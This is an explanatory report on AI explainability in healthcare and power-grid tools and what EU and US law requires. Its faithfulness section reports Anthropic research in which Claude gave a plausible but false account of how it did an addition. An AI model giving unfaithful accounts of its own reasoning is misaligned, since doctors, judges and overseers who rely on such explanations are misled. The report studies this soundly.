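# Explainability as a legal requirement for AI in healthcare and infrastructure

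## What it means to explain an AI decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is a field of research and regulation that aims to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. It matters most for critical systems, whose failure can endanger life, health or an essential service such as electricity or water. *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines explainability as the property of an AI system that lets a particular audience understand why the system behaves as it does. According to the same document, specialists use "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency" inconsistently.

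In the sense closest to legal usage, an explanation is an answer to someone's question about why or how a system produced an output. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, take this definition from ordinary-language philosophy. They prefer it to definitions that require a strictly causal account or one that fits each listener's mental model. Nobody can therefore judge an explanation without knowing the question it answers, and people can ask quite different questions about the same system.

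### A sepsis score, a language model and a grid tool

Many hospitals use software to watch for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, a US vendor of electronic patient records, sells a model that computes a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication among the model's inputs. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the model's second version.

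In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed that version through 227,091 patient encounters in four US health systems. When they set the alarm threshold to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the flagged encounters did not involve sepsis. The threshold ranged from a score of 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. At those thresholds, a patient scoring 30 would set off an alarm in Michigan but not in Atlanta, so even the score needs some explanation.

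A large language model that advises a doctor takes a description of the patient in ordinary prose and answers in prose, perhaps recommending a drug for high blood pressure. Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2025), in *Explainability in the age of large language models for healthcare*, picture such models giving step-by-step rationales during consultations, citing clinical guidelines. They rate the risk of this use as high even when a clinician oversees it.

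The infrastructure example comes from electricity transmission. When a line nears its safe limit, operators can sometimes relieve it by switching equipment between busbars, the conductors that join lines together inside a substation, but the number of possible combinations is enormous. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes a tool at the Dutch grid operator TenneT that uses mathematical optimisation to recommend switching actions for the same day and the day ahead. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) instead trained a small neural network to choose among 219 switching actions on a simulated grid with 14 substations and 20 lines.

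### Why a trained network has no readable rule

Epic's first sepsis model, from 2018, was a logistic regression. A model of this kind multiplies each input x by a fixed coefficient b, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Suppose the coefficient for heart rate were 0.02 per beat per minute. A heart rate 30 beats per minute higher would add 0.6 to the sum and multiply the predicted odds of sepsis by about 1.8, whatever the patient's other values. Anyone who has the coefficients can recompute a score by hand and see what each input contributed.

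The second version, which Epic released in 2022, adds up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree is a branching sequence of tests, such as whether a laboratory value exceeds some threshold. The training procedure adds each new tree to correct the errors of the trees before it. A person can follow one tree, but a large collection is much harder to follow. In the grid study, a single tree had 199 nodes, while a "forest" of 100 trees had 190,628.

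Each unit in a neural network computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and passes the result through a fixed non-linear function. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts all the weights to improve the results, and no engineer assigns a meaning to any of them. The grid network is tiny by current standards, with two hidden layers of 256 units, yet the connections between those two layers alone have 65,536 weights. An engineer could print every weight in the network, and the printout would specify exactly what the network computes, but it would contain no rule such as "if line 11 is near its limit, reconfigure substation 8". If the network follows anything like that rule, the rule is spread across thousands of weights that also affect its other decisions.

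This opacity is separate from commercial secrecy. Both of Epic's models are proprietary, and a doctor cannot use even a simple formula to understand a decision if the formula is secret.

Language models present the same difficulty on a far larger scale. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) says that Claude models learn their own strategies during training, and that the strategies lie within the billions of calculations behind each word of a model's output. It describes the strategies as "inscrutable to us", meaning the models' developers.

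Besides being larger, a language model differs from a small risk model in its inputs and outputs. The sepsis model takes a fixed list of named inputs and returns one number, which researchers can later compare with what happened to the patient. A language model takes and returns free text. One answer may contain a diagnosis, a dose and a warning, and a doctor could reasonably ask about each separately. Mesinovic and colleagues point out that the same input can also produce a different output on a second run, because generation involves chance. A true explanation of why the model recommended a drug may therefore include the fact that it would have recommended something else on another run.

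### Four meanings of explanation

People who ask for an explanation of an AI decision may want any of four things. The patient in these examples is invented.

| What people mean | Question | Example from the sepsis score |
|---|---|---|
| A record of what happened | What went in, what came out, who acted? | At 03:15 version 2 computed a score of 41 from these stored values; a nurse dismissed the alarm at 03:20 |
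| A description of the system in general | How does it work, and how well? | It is a collection of decision trees with local fine-tuning, and most of its alarms are false |
| The reasons for one output | Why this score for this patient? | A fast pulse and a high lactate reading raised it most |
| A justification | Was the output right? | The patient showed signs of infection and failing organs, so clinical criteria supported an alarm |

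A record of a decision, the reasons for it and a general description of the system can each exist without the others. A hospital may have a complete record of the 03:15 alarm without knowing which readings drove the score. The record provides traceability, the ability to reconstruct afterwards what went into a system, which version ran, what came out and who acted on it. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline for trustworthy healthcare AI, lists traceability and explainability as separate principles, and Basile, Villaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, observe that people often confuse the two. A system may also show a nurse the reasons for a score without recording them. Knowing from the general description that most alarms are false does not establish whether this one is false or why it sounded.

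The sharpest distinction is between the reasons for a decision and its justification. Sovrano and colleagues count an explanation as accurate if it correctly shows that a model discriminates against some group. Such an explanation gives the true reasons for an indefensible decision. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, gives the example of a credit model in which an applicant's age of 55 contributed 40 percent towards a rejection. This explains the rejection to the applicant but doesn't show that it was right. Conversely, a doctor can justify ordering blood cultures by pointing to a patient's fever and low blood pressure, whatever the model computed.

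Legal scholars disagree about how explanation relates to justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as one part of justification, which must also show why the decision is right and just. Górski contrasts the two and argues that consumers need justification, because technical explanations often achieve only formal compliance. This argument is persuasive for loan applicants, to whom a lender owes grounds it can defend, but it applies poorly to accidents. After a blackout, an investigator who receives a sound engineering case for a switching action still does not know why the tool recommended it, or whether the same cause will produce a bad recommendation in the future. A justification also need not describe how the model works, so an institution can write a good one for an output that the model reached on a bad basis.

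### Who is asking

*What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, distinguishes three audiences: staff who use a system's output, people the decision affects, and auditors or other outside reviewers.

Clinicians and grid operators have to act, sometimes within minutes, so they usually need to know whether to rely on a particular output and what to check first. Telling a nurse that a lactate reading raised the sepsis score is useful if it prompts her to check whether the sample is current. A grid operator wants to know which overload a switching action relieves and which other lines it will strain.

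The affected person, such as a patient, may want to contest the decision. It helps to know the reasons for it, whether the data were correct, and whom to ask for a human review. The ICO treats these as separate types of explanation. In the grid case, a switching error can cut off a whole town, but the decision isn't about any particular household, so a personal right to reasons is hard to apply.

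Auditors and accident investigators arrive later, with more time and usually more expertise. They ask what input the system received, which version ran and whether it treats similar cases alike. They cannot count on reproducing a language model's answer by running the model again, so they depend on whatever the hospital stored at the time.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that researchers must distinguish the two. For example, researchers at Anthropic traced the activity inside Claude as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the total while another worked out the last digit, and together they produced 95. When the researchers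 asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. That explanation is plausible because the method is correct and gives 95, but it is unfaithful because the model had used a different method.

A false explanation of a model's output matters little in arithmetic but can do more harm in law and medicine. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false account of how the model reached it. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst combination. In medicine, Basile and colleagues warn of clinicians who trust a wrong prediction because a heatmap, an overlay marking the regions that supposedly mattered to the model, highlights a biologically sensible part of the image.

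Readers cannot tell whether an explanation reflects how the model works just by reading it carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg reason that if readers understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations than without does not settle the question either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the better-looking highlights and make fewer mistakes, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

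The medical literature sometimes blurs the distinction between faithfulness and justification. Mesinovic and colleagues propose testing faithfulness by checking whether a model's explanation for choosing a blood-pressure drug agrees with clinical guidelines. By Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that check concerns justification. A model could choose the drug because of an irrelevant detail in the notes and still cite the guideline correctly. Real tests of faithfulness are indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes their results as varying across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expect faithfulness to be a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model's process and so loses information.

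### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

An AI system's output can be explained in two broad ways. An intrinsically interpretable model, such as a logistic regression or a small decision tree, is simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after the model produces its output. One common form, feature attribution, scores how much each input contributed to the output.

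In the grid study, Dmitruka and Freivalds trained a decision tree to imitate their neural network. The tree can serve as a controller or as an explanation of the network. As a controller, it can be inspected directly, and its first test checks which busbar a particular piece of equipment is on. As an explanation, it is much weaker, because it picked the network's preferred action in only 78.3 percent of test states. When the researchers measured which inputs mattered, they also found that the network relied mainly on how heavily loaded the lines were, while the tree relied mainly on how the substations were configured. An operator who read the tree to learn why the network had acted would get a clear and sensible answer that was often wrong. Running the tree in place of the network removes that mismatch, because the operator is then reading the model that made the decision.

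Jacovi and Goldberg add that any claim that a method is "inherently interpretable" should be verified. For example, researchers once treated attention weights, the numbers that determine how a language model mixes information from different words, as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### The NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a compact checklist for systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

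- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it has enough confidence in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so an explanation that is both false and unintelligible would satisfy it. Explanation accuracy corresponds to faithfulness and does not depend on whether the decision was correct, because a system can accurately explain how it made a mistake. "Meaningful" is close to plausibility but not identical, since a doctor may fully understand an explanation and still reject it.

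Accuracy and meaningfulness can also conflict. Phillips and colleagues cite the US weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which leaves out why forecasters expect a tornado. The short alert suits people who need to take shelter but would be useless to an engineer debugging the forecast.

A system's knowledge limits determine when it should decline to answer. Phillips and colleagues illustrate them with a program that identifies birds. A user may submit a picture of an apple, which the program was not designed to identify, or a photograph too blurred for it to identify the bird confidently. In both cases the program should report the problem instead of naming a species.

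The sepsis score has a limit of the second kind. In Epic's own tests, scores varied widely during a patient's first hour if no complete blood count was available yet, and the company recommends disregarding those scores. Wong and colleagues followed that advice, so they left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the health system.

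## What European law requires to be explained, and to whom

Two European laws govern explanations of AI decisions in hospitals and infrastructure. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies its strictest requirements to "high-risk" systems. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, mainly to postpone those requirements. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to information about some automated decisions.

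Most of the AI Act concerns what one organisation owes another. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) summarises the two main roles. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system professionally and under its own authority. If Epic sold its sepsis score in Europe, Epic would be the provider and each hospital using it would be a deployer. The patient would be an affected person, whose right to an explanation under the Act rests on a single short article.

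### Which systems the duties cover

A system can be high-risk under either of two annexes. Annex I lists EU product laws, including those on medical devices. An AI system that is such a product, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if that product's law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Annex III lists uses, such as credit scoring and the dispatch of ambulances.

The law firm Taylor Wessing concludes that the vast majority of AI medical devices are high-risk under Annex I, because device law requires a notified body, an independent organisation with official approval, to assess them. It gives diagnostic imaging and clinical decision support as examples. A sepsis score would almost certainly be high-risk under Annex I too, as would a language model that its maker sells for advising doctors. A general chatbot that a doctor chooses to consult would not, because its provider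 didn't intend it for medical use.

Under Article 25 of the Act, a hospital that turns a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool can become the tool's provider. The chatbot's maker must then give the hospital technical documentation, a description of known failure modes and technical access, unless the maker has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the maker does so in its terms of use, the hospital could owe explanations that only the maker could supply.

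For infrastructure, point 2 of Annex III covers safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One clear example, from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, is AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A tool that recommends switching actions, like TenneT's, is harder to classify. The 2026 amendment excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance or improve efficiency, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

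Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports two examples of this test from the Commission's draft guidelines. An AI system that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance could cause carbon monoxide poisoning if it failed, whereas one that schedules heating could cause only discomfort or higher bills. The grid tool looks closer to the gas appliance, because a bad switching action can overload a line and black out a town. An operator approves each action, but under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk.

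### What the provider must tell the deployer

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the type and degree of transparency must be "appropriate", but the article does not require any particular method of explanation.

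The provider must also supply instructions for use that state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy and the foreseeable risks. "Where applicable", the instructions must also describe the system's technical ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. Read literally, this clause requires the provider to describe only the explanation features the system already has. If a sepsis product shows nurses which readings raised a patient's score, the instructions must describe that feature, but the clause does not require the provider to add it to a product that shows only the score.

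The words "where applicable" also qualify a separate duty to include information in the instructions that helps deployers interpret the output. But the opening paragraph of Article 13 requires every high-risk system to be interpretable, without that qualifier. The most coherent reading is that "where applicable" limits what the instructions must contain, not the duty to design an interpretable system. On that reading, a provider could not excuse itself by arguing that its model is too complex to interpret.

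A provider could still argue that interpreting an output doesn't require knowing the reasons for it. If the instructions for a sepsis score warn that most alarms are false, a nurse knows to treat an alarm as a prompt to examine the patient, even if she has no idea what caused it. But she can't check whether the reading behind the alarm is out of date unless she knows which reading it was. Article 13 supports either position, and the technical standards now in preparation may do more to settle the question.

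Explanations can also create new mistakes. Günther and colleagues describe a doctor reading a chart of feature attributions from a diagnostic model. Among similar patients, the contribution of age rises with age, so the doctor would naturally infer that the model predicts a higher risk for older patients. For one patient in the chart, however, a higher age would lower the predicted risk, because the contributions of other inputs also change with age. The researchers propose that each explanation come with an "explanation card" stating which conclusions it supports, and argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13. The idea fits the article well, since it makes the provider responsible for preventing misreadings, but the researchers leave testing with users to future work.

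### What the person in charge must be able to do

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, spot malfunctions and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely. They must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

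All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The item on interpreting outputs also refers to the interpretation tools and methods "available", so it does not oblige a provider to invent new ones.

A person can override an output by pressing a button, but needs some reason to doubt the output to decide when to press it. A control room operator can find one without an explanation of the model, by simulating a recommended switching action and seeing which lines it would overload. A nurse cannot simulate a patient in this way. She can examine him and order tests, but the results may take hours, and a sepsis alarm is useful only if it saves those hours. The same article could therefore require more explanation for a sepsis score than for a grid tool.

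### What authorities receive

Under Article 11, the provider must prepare technical documentation before it sells the system. National authorities and notified bodies use this documentation to check whether the system complies with the Act. Annex IV sets the minimum contents, which include the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider must also assess which technical measures deployers need in order to interpret the outputs.

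This is the most detailed description of a system that the Act requires, but patients and hospitals have no general right to read it. Because it describes the system as a whole, a provider can complete it for a neural network without being able to explain why the network produced a particular output. The 2026 amendment lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, supply the same elements on a simplified form.

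A company that builds a medical product on another firm's language model may lack even the general information. Article 25, as amended, requires the two firms to agree in writing on what information and technical access the model's supplier will provide.

### The affected person's right

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation from the deployer, so a patient would ask the hospital, not the software company. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the right applies when the deployer has made a decision based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree. The person must also believe that the decision adversely affects her health, safety or fundamental rights. She may then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements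 of the decision.

Suppose software in an emergency department places a patient in the least urgent group, and a nurse confirms the ranking. The hospital would have to explain that software proposed the ranking and that a nurse reviewed it. It is less clear whether the hospital must also say which facts led the software to rank the patient low. If the nurse made her own assessment, her reasons are the main elements of the decision. If she merely accepted the ranking, the only reasons for the decision are the facts that led the software to it, and an explanation without them would have almost no content.

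The restriction to Annex III excludes most medical AI, because diagnostic and treatment software is high-risk through Annex I. Point 5 of Annex III does cover several uses close to medicine: deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services, pricing health insurance, classifying emergency calls and triaging emergency patients. In the European Commission's examples, software that checks whether someone qualifies for a publicly run mammogram programme is covered, while software that only identifies people who need preventive care is not, provided nobody uses its output to control access. The Commission also gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits. This software is not high-risk because the official must also read the reports, so the patient's right to an explanation depends on whether the official does.

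The Commission's examples of emergency triage cover only systems that work "without performing clinical assessment". On that view, patients have a right to an explanation when software ranks them in a queue but not when it diagnoses them. The Act's wording leaves some room for a broader view, because Article 43, as amended, provides for systems that are both medical devices and within an Annex III category. Read literally, a clinical triage device of this kind is "listed in Annex III", so Article 86 should cover it.

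National medical law already requires doctors to explain their diagnosis and treatment to patients, which is one defence of the gap. But that duty concerns the doctor's own reasons, so a doctor who does not know why the software flagged a patient cannot explain the flag to them.

Article 86 also excludes the critical infrastructure systems listed in point 2 of Annex III. The exclusion changes little for most switching actions, because they do not single out a particular person. It would matter if an AI system chose which streets to disconnect during a power shortage and cut off someone on a home ventilator. Article 86 would give her no right to find out why her street was disconnected first.

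### When the duties begin

Articles 11, 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time.

Some systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as its design stays unchanged. A sepsis product first sold in Europe in July 2028 could therefore be installed in new hospitals in 2029 without the information that Article 13 requires. A significant design change ends the exemption, and replacing a logistic regression with a collection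 of decision trees, as Epic did in 2022, would probably count. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

The date Article 86 takes effect is less clear. The amendment postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so formally it has applied since 2 August 2026. An unofficial online edition of the Act, artificialintelligenceact.eu, follows this reading, giving the 2026 date for *Article 86* and the later dates for *Article 14*.

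However, the right has little application before December 2027, because it covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes the Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The exemption for older systems also limits the right, because the whole Act, not just Chapter III, applies to operators of those systems only if the design changes significantly after the postponed date.

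The text favours the hospital, although a patient could make a good policy argument that Annex III already lists the systems and that a hospital can explain its own decision without technical standards. She would also face a practical obstacle, because the deployer's duty under Article 26 to tell people that it uses such a system to help make decisions about them does not start until December 2027 either.

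### The right under data protection law

Article 15 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data that an organisation holds about them. If a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. Under Article 22, an organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses health data.

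On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what counts as meaningful information in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the facts. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract worth ten euros a month because her credit standing was too low according to an automated assessment. CK asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had made the assessment, how it had reached this result. An Austrian court found that the firm had neither given her meaningful information nor adequately explained why it could not.

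The Court of Justice held that the firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither the algorithm itself nor a description of every computational step is enough. The words "actually applied" amount to a requirement of faithfulness, because a convincing account of some other procedure would not satisfy the ruling.

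The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result, which is called a counterfactual explanation. Günther and colleagues show how such an explanation can be true and still mislead. In their example, a bank tells a rejected applicant to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She saves for two years and applies again, but the same model may now reject her because she is two years older. The bank correctly described how the model would have responded if only her balance had been different when she first applied, but she took the statement as advice.

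Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much that person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court held that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. A vendor of a proprietary risk score therefore cannot refuse to explain it simply by calling its model secret, though the patient may still receive less information than the authority or court does.

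In medicine, the main obstacle to requiring an explanation under the GDPR is the word "solely". A nurse who examines a patient after a sepsis alarm and then calls a doctor has not left the decision to the software. However, the Court held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. By analogy, a hospital where staff confirm nearly every triage ranking within seconds might owe its patients an explanation. The analogy is weaker for a sepsis alarm that staff often dismiss.

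Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an argument that the article may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides much of the same right. This seems right for credit scores. In hospitals, a person usually makes the final decision, so Article 86 could have added a great deal there if it had covered medical devices.

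The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to recast Article 22 as a list of conditions under which organisations may make solely automated decisions. A contract could then justify such a decision even if a human could have made it. The draft would also let organisations refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. Organisations might well raise this objection against patients gathering evidence for a malpractice claim. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* confirms that the GDPR amendments did not pass with the changes to the AI Act. According to Kowalski, a European Parliament committee had yet to decide on them in mid-August 2026.

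### The proposal to move medical devices

Manufacturers of medical devices object to having to follow both device law and the AI Act for one product. Taylor Wessing reports that trade associations such as MedTech Europe asked for a single route to compliance through device law. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would largely meet this request by making device law the main framework and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent.

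The method is to move device law from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the AI Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and Articles 11, 13 and 14 are not among them. As the Act is worded, Article 86 would also stop applying to a clinical triage device that falls within Annex III.

The main objection to such a move appears in the 2026 amendment. Its recitals state that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, including a lack of transparency, and that it complements product law without duplicating it. If that is correct, removing the AI Act's requirements leaves a gap unless device law adds equivalents. When legislators moved machinery to Section B in July 2026, they addressed this problem by ordering the Commission to write the corresponding requirements into machinery law by 2 August 2028. The effect on hospitals would depend on whether the device reform includes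 a similar instruction and whether the Commission meets the deadline.

Parliament has tended to side with the manufacturers. During the negotiations on the 2026 amendment, it proposed moving all the product laws in Section A, but the final compromise moved only machinery. RAPS, a professional association for regulatory specialists, reports that the health committee has since endorsed the device reform with some changes (*EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The reform still needs the agreement of the full Parliament and the national governments.

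Even if it fails, the duties on medical devices may be narrowed before they apply. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law and other product laws already give equivalent protection. In those cases, the Commission may limit specific requirements, including those of Articles 13 and 14.

### Who is owed what

The table applies if the device reform has not become law and each system reaches the market after the duties for that system take effect. It includes emergency triage for comparison.

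| System | Route into the AI Act | Staff who use it | Affected person | Authorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis score | Annex I, as a medical device | Instructions for use and the means to interpret and override scores, from 2 August 2028 | No right under Article 86; GDPR information only if the score in effect decides | Technical documentation, from 2 August 2028 |
| Language model that advises doctors | Annex I if the provider intends medical use; a general chatbot stays outside | As for the sepsis score; for a general chatbot, nothing under Articles 13 and 14 | As for the sepsis score | As for the sepsis score; none under Article 11 for a general chatbot |
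| Grid switching tool | Annex III, point 2, if it is a safety component | Instructions for use and the means to interpret and override recommendations, from 2 December 2027 | No right under Article 86; the GDPR right rarely fits, as few switching decisions concern one person | Technical documentation, from 2 December 2027 |
| Emergency triage without clinical assessment | Annex III, point 5 | Instructions for use and the means to interpret and override rankings, from 2 December 2027 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision, probably from 2 December 2027; GDPR information if the ranking in effect decides | Technical documentation, from 2 December 2027 |

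## What medical and infrastructure regulators ask for

In the United States, clinical software does not legally count as a medical device if doctors can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves and it meets three other conditions. Its developer can then sell it without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By contrast, the AI Act requires the systems it regulates most strictly to be interpretable. Infrastructure regulators have mostly issued advice, and aviation regulators' advice is the most detailed about who needs which explanation.

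### Four conditions for avoiding device regulation

The exemption comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's interpretation. Software is exempt only if its intended function meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
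2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables her to review the basis of the recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about an individual patient.

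The criteria are law, but the FDA's guidance is not binding, so a developer may satisfy the fourth criterion in a way the guidance does not describe.

The first two criteria sort software by its inputs. A single blood glucose result from a laboratory counts as medical information, as does a radiologist's written report. A stream of readings from a glucose sensor counts as a pattern, and a scan counts as an image. A neural network that reads X-rays is therefore a device, however well its developer can explain it. The third criterion excludes software for patients and their carers, and software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement.

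### What the doctor must be able to review

For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell the professional what the software is for and which patients it suits. Developers should also list the inputs it needs and describe in plain language how it works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in validation studies. The output should show relevant facts about the patient, including any missing or unexpected data. These recommendations apply however complex the software is and whether or not it is proprietary. The FDA also warns against information overload and says some developers may need to test their explanations with users.

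One FDA example that meets the fourth criterion shows how much detail the agency expects. In it, a program applies clinical guidelines to list treatment options for patients with kidney failure. The program identifies the guidelines, shows how the patient's data match their criteria and reports any missing inputs.

The second program suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's record and the radiologist's findings. Its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its purpose, intended users and summary performance. The program still fails because the doctor cannot tell which information from the record it considers or which variables most influenced the recommendation. She also lacks details about the training and validation data that would help her judge whether the results apply to her patients.

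To meet the last of these, developers must give the reasons for an individual output. A general description of the model is not enough. A feature attribution might meet this requirement, but the FDA does not name a method or set a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Developers also decide whether their own software is exempt, so the agency may not examine the explanations before doctors start using the software.

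The word "basis" is harder to apply to language models. In the kidney example, the guideline is the reason for the recommendation because the software only applies that guideline. But a language model can cite a suitable guideline that did not affect its choice of drug. On a strict reading, that guideline is not the basis of the recommendation, so the model fails the criterion.

The statute gives some support to a more lenient reading, because its stated aim is that professionals should not rely primarily on the software. A doctor who checks the drug against a guideline is relying on her own judgement, however the model produced its recommendation. The mammogram example fits the strict reading better. A doctor could check those follow-up options against guidelines too, but the FDA still expects her to see the variables that influenced them.

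### Urgent decisions

The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. The agency adds that automation bias increases under time pressure. A hurried user may follow bad advice or fail to act because the software did not prompt her.

The FDA lists a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. Software that analyses a patient's data to detect a life-threatening condition and alert staff fails the third or fourth criterion, so adding a list of the readings that raised the score would not exempt it. The FDA can also treat two otherwise identical products differently because of the time frame they predict. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test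 can avoid enforcement, but if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, the FDA treats it as a device that needs oversight.

The FDA issued a new version of the guidance on 29 January 2026 with what its revision note describes as a minor correction, deleting a reference to time-critical decisions to match the 6 January version. That version had replaced guidance from 2022, which had attracted criticism, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

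The January changes moved the question of urgency towards the fourth criterion, but the result for a sepsis alarm is the same. The National Law Review explains that the FDA removed most of the wording under which software for time-critical decisions automatically failed the third criterion, though one such passage remained, perhaps by oversight. The correction of 29 January seems to have fixed this. The FDA also said it would consider urgency and the level of automation when judging whether a professional can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations.

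Software that gives a single recommendation, such as a particular antibiotic, still fails the third criterion in principle. But the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For these products, one of the main remaining questions is whether the doctor can review the basis for the recommendation.

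### What a device has to show instead

Software that fails the fourth criterion can still reach the market as a device. Unless the FDA exempts that type of device or chooses not to enforce the rules, the developer must usually show that the product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. If there is no similar device, the developer must provide direct evidence of safety and effectiveness. Device law requires adequate instructions and labelling, and the FDA can impose further conditions on particular types of device, but no general rule requires reasons for each output.

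The rules therefore let developers offer an explanation instead of evidence that a product works. An opaque sepsis alarm can enter hospitals if its developer satisfies the FDA that it works, while a treatment recommender whose basis doctors can review may enter without the FDA seeing any test results. This exemption is reasonable if doctors do review the basis and catch the errors. If they don't, neither the FDA's review nor the doctors' protects patients from the exempt product's errors.

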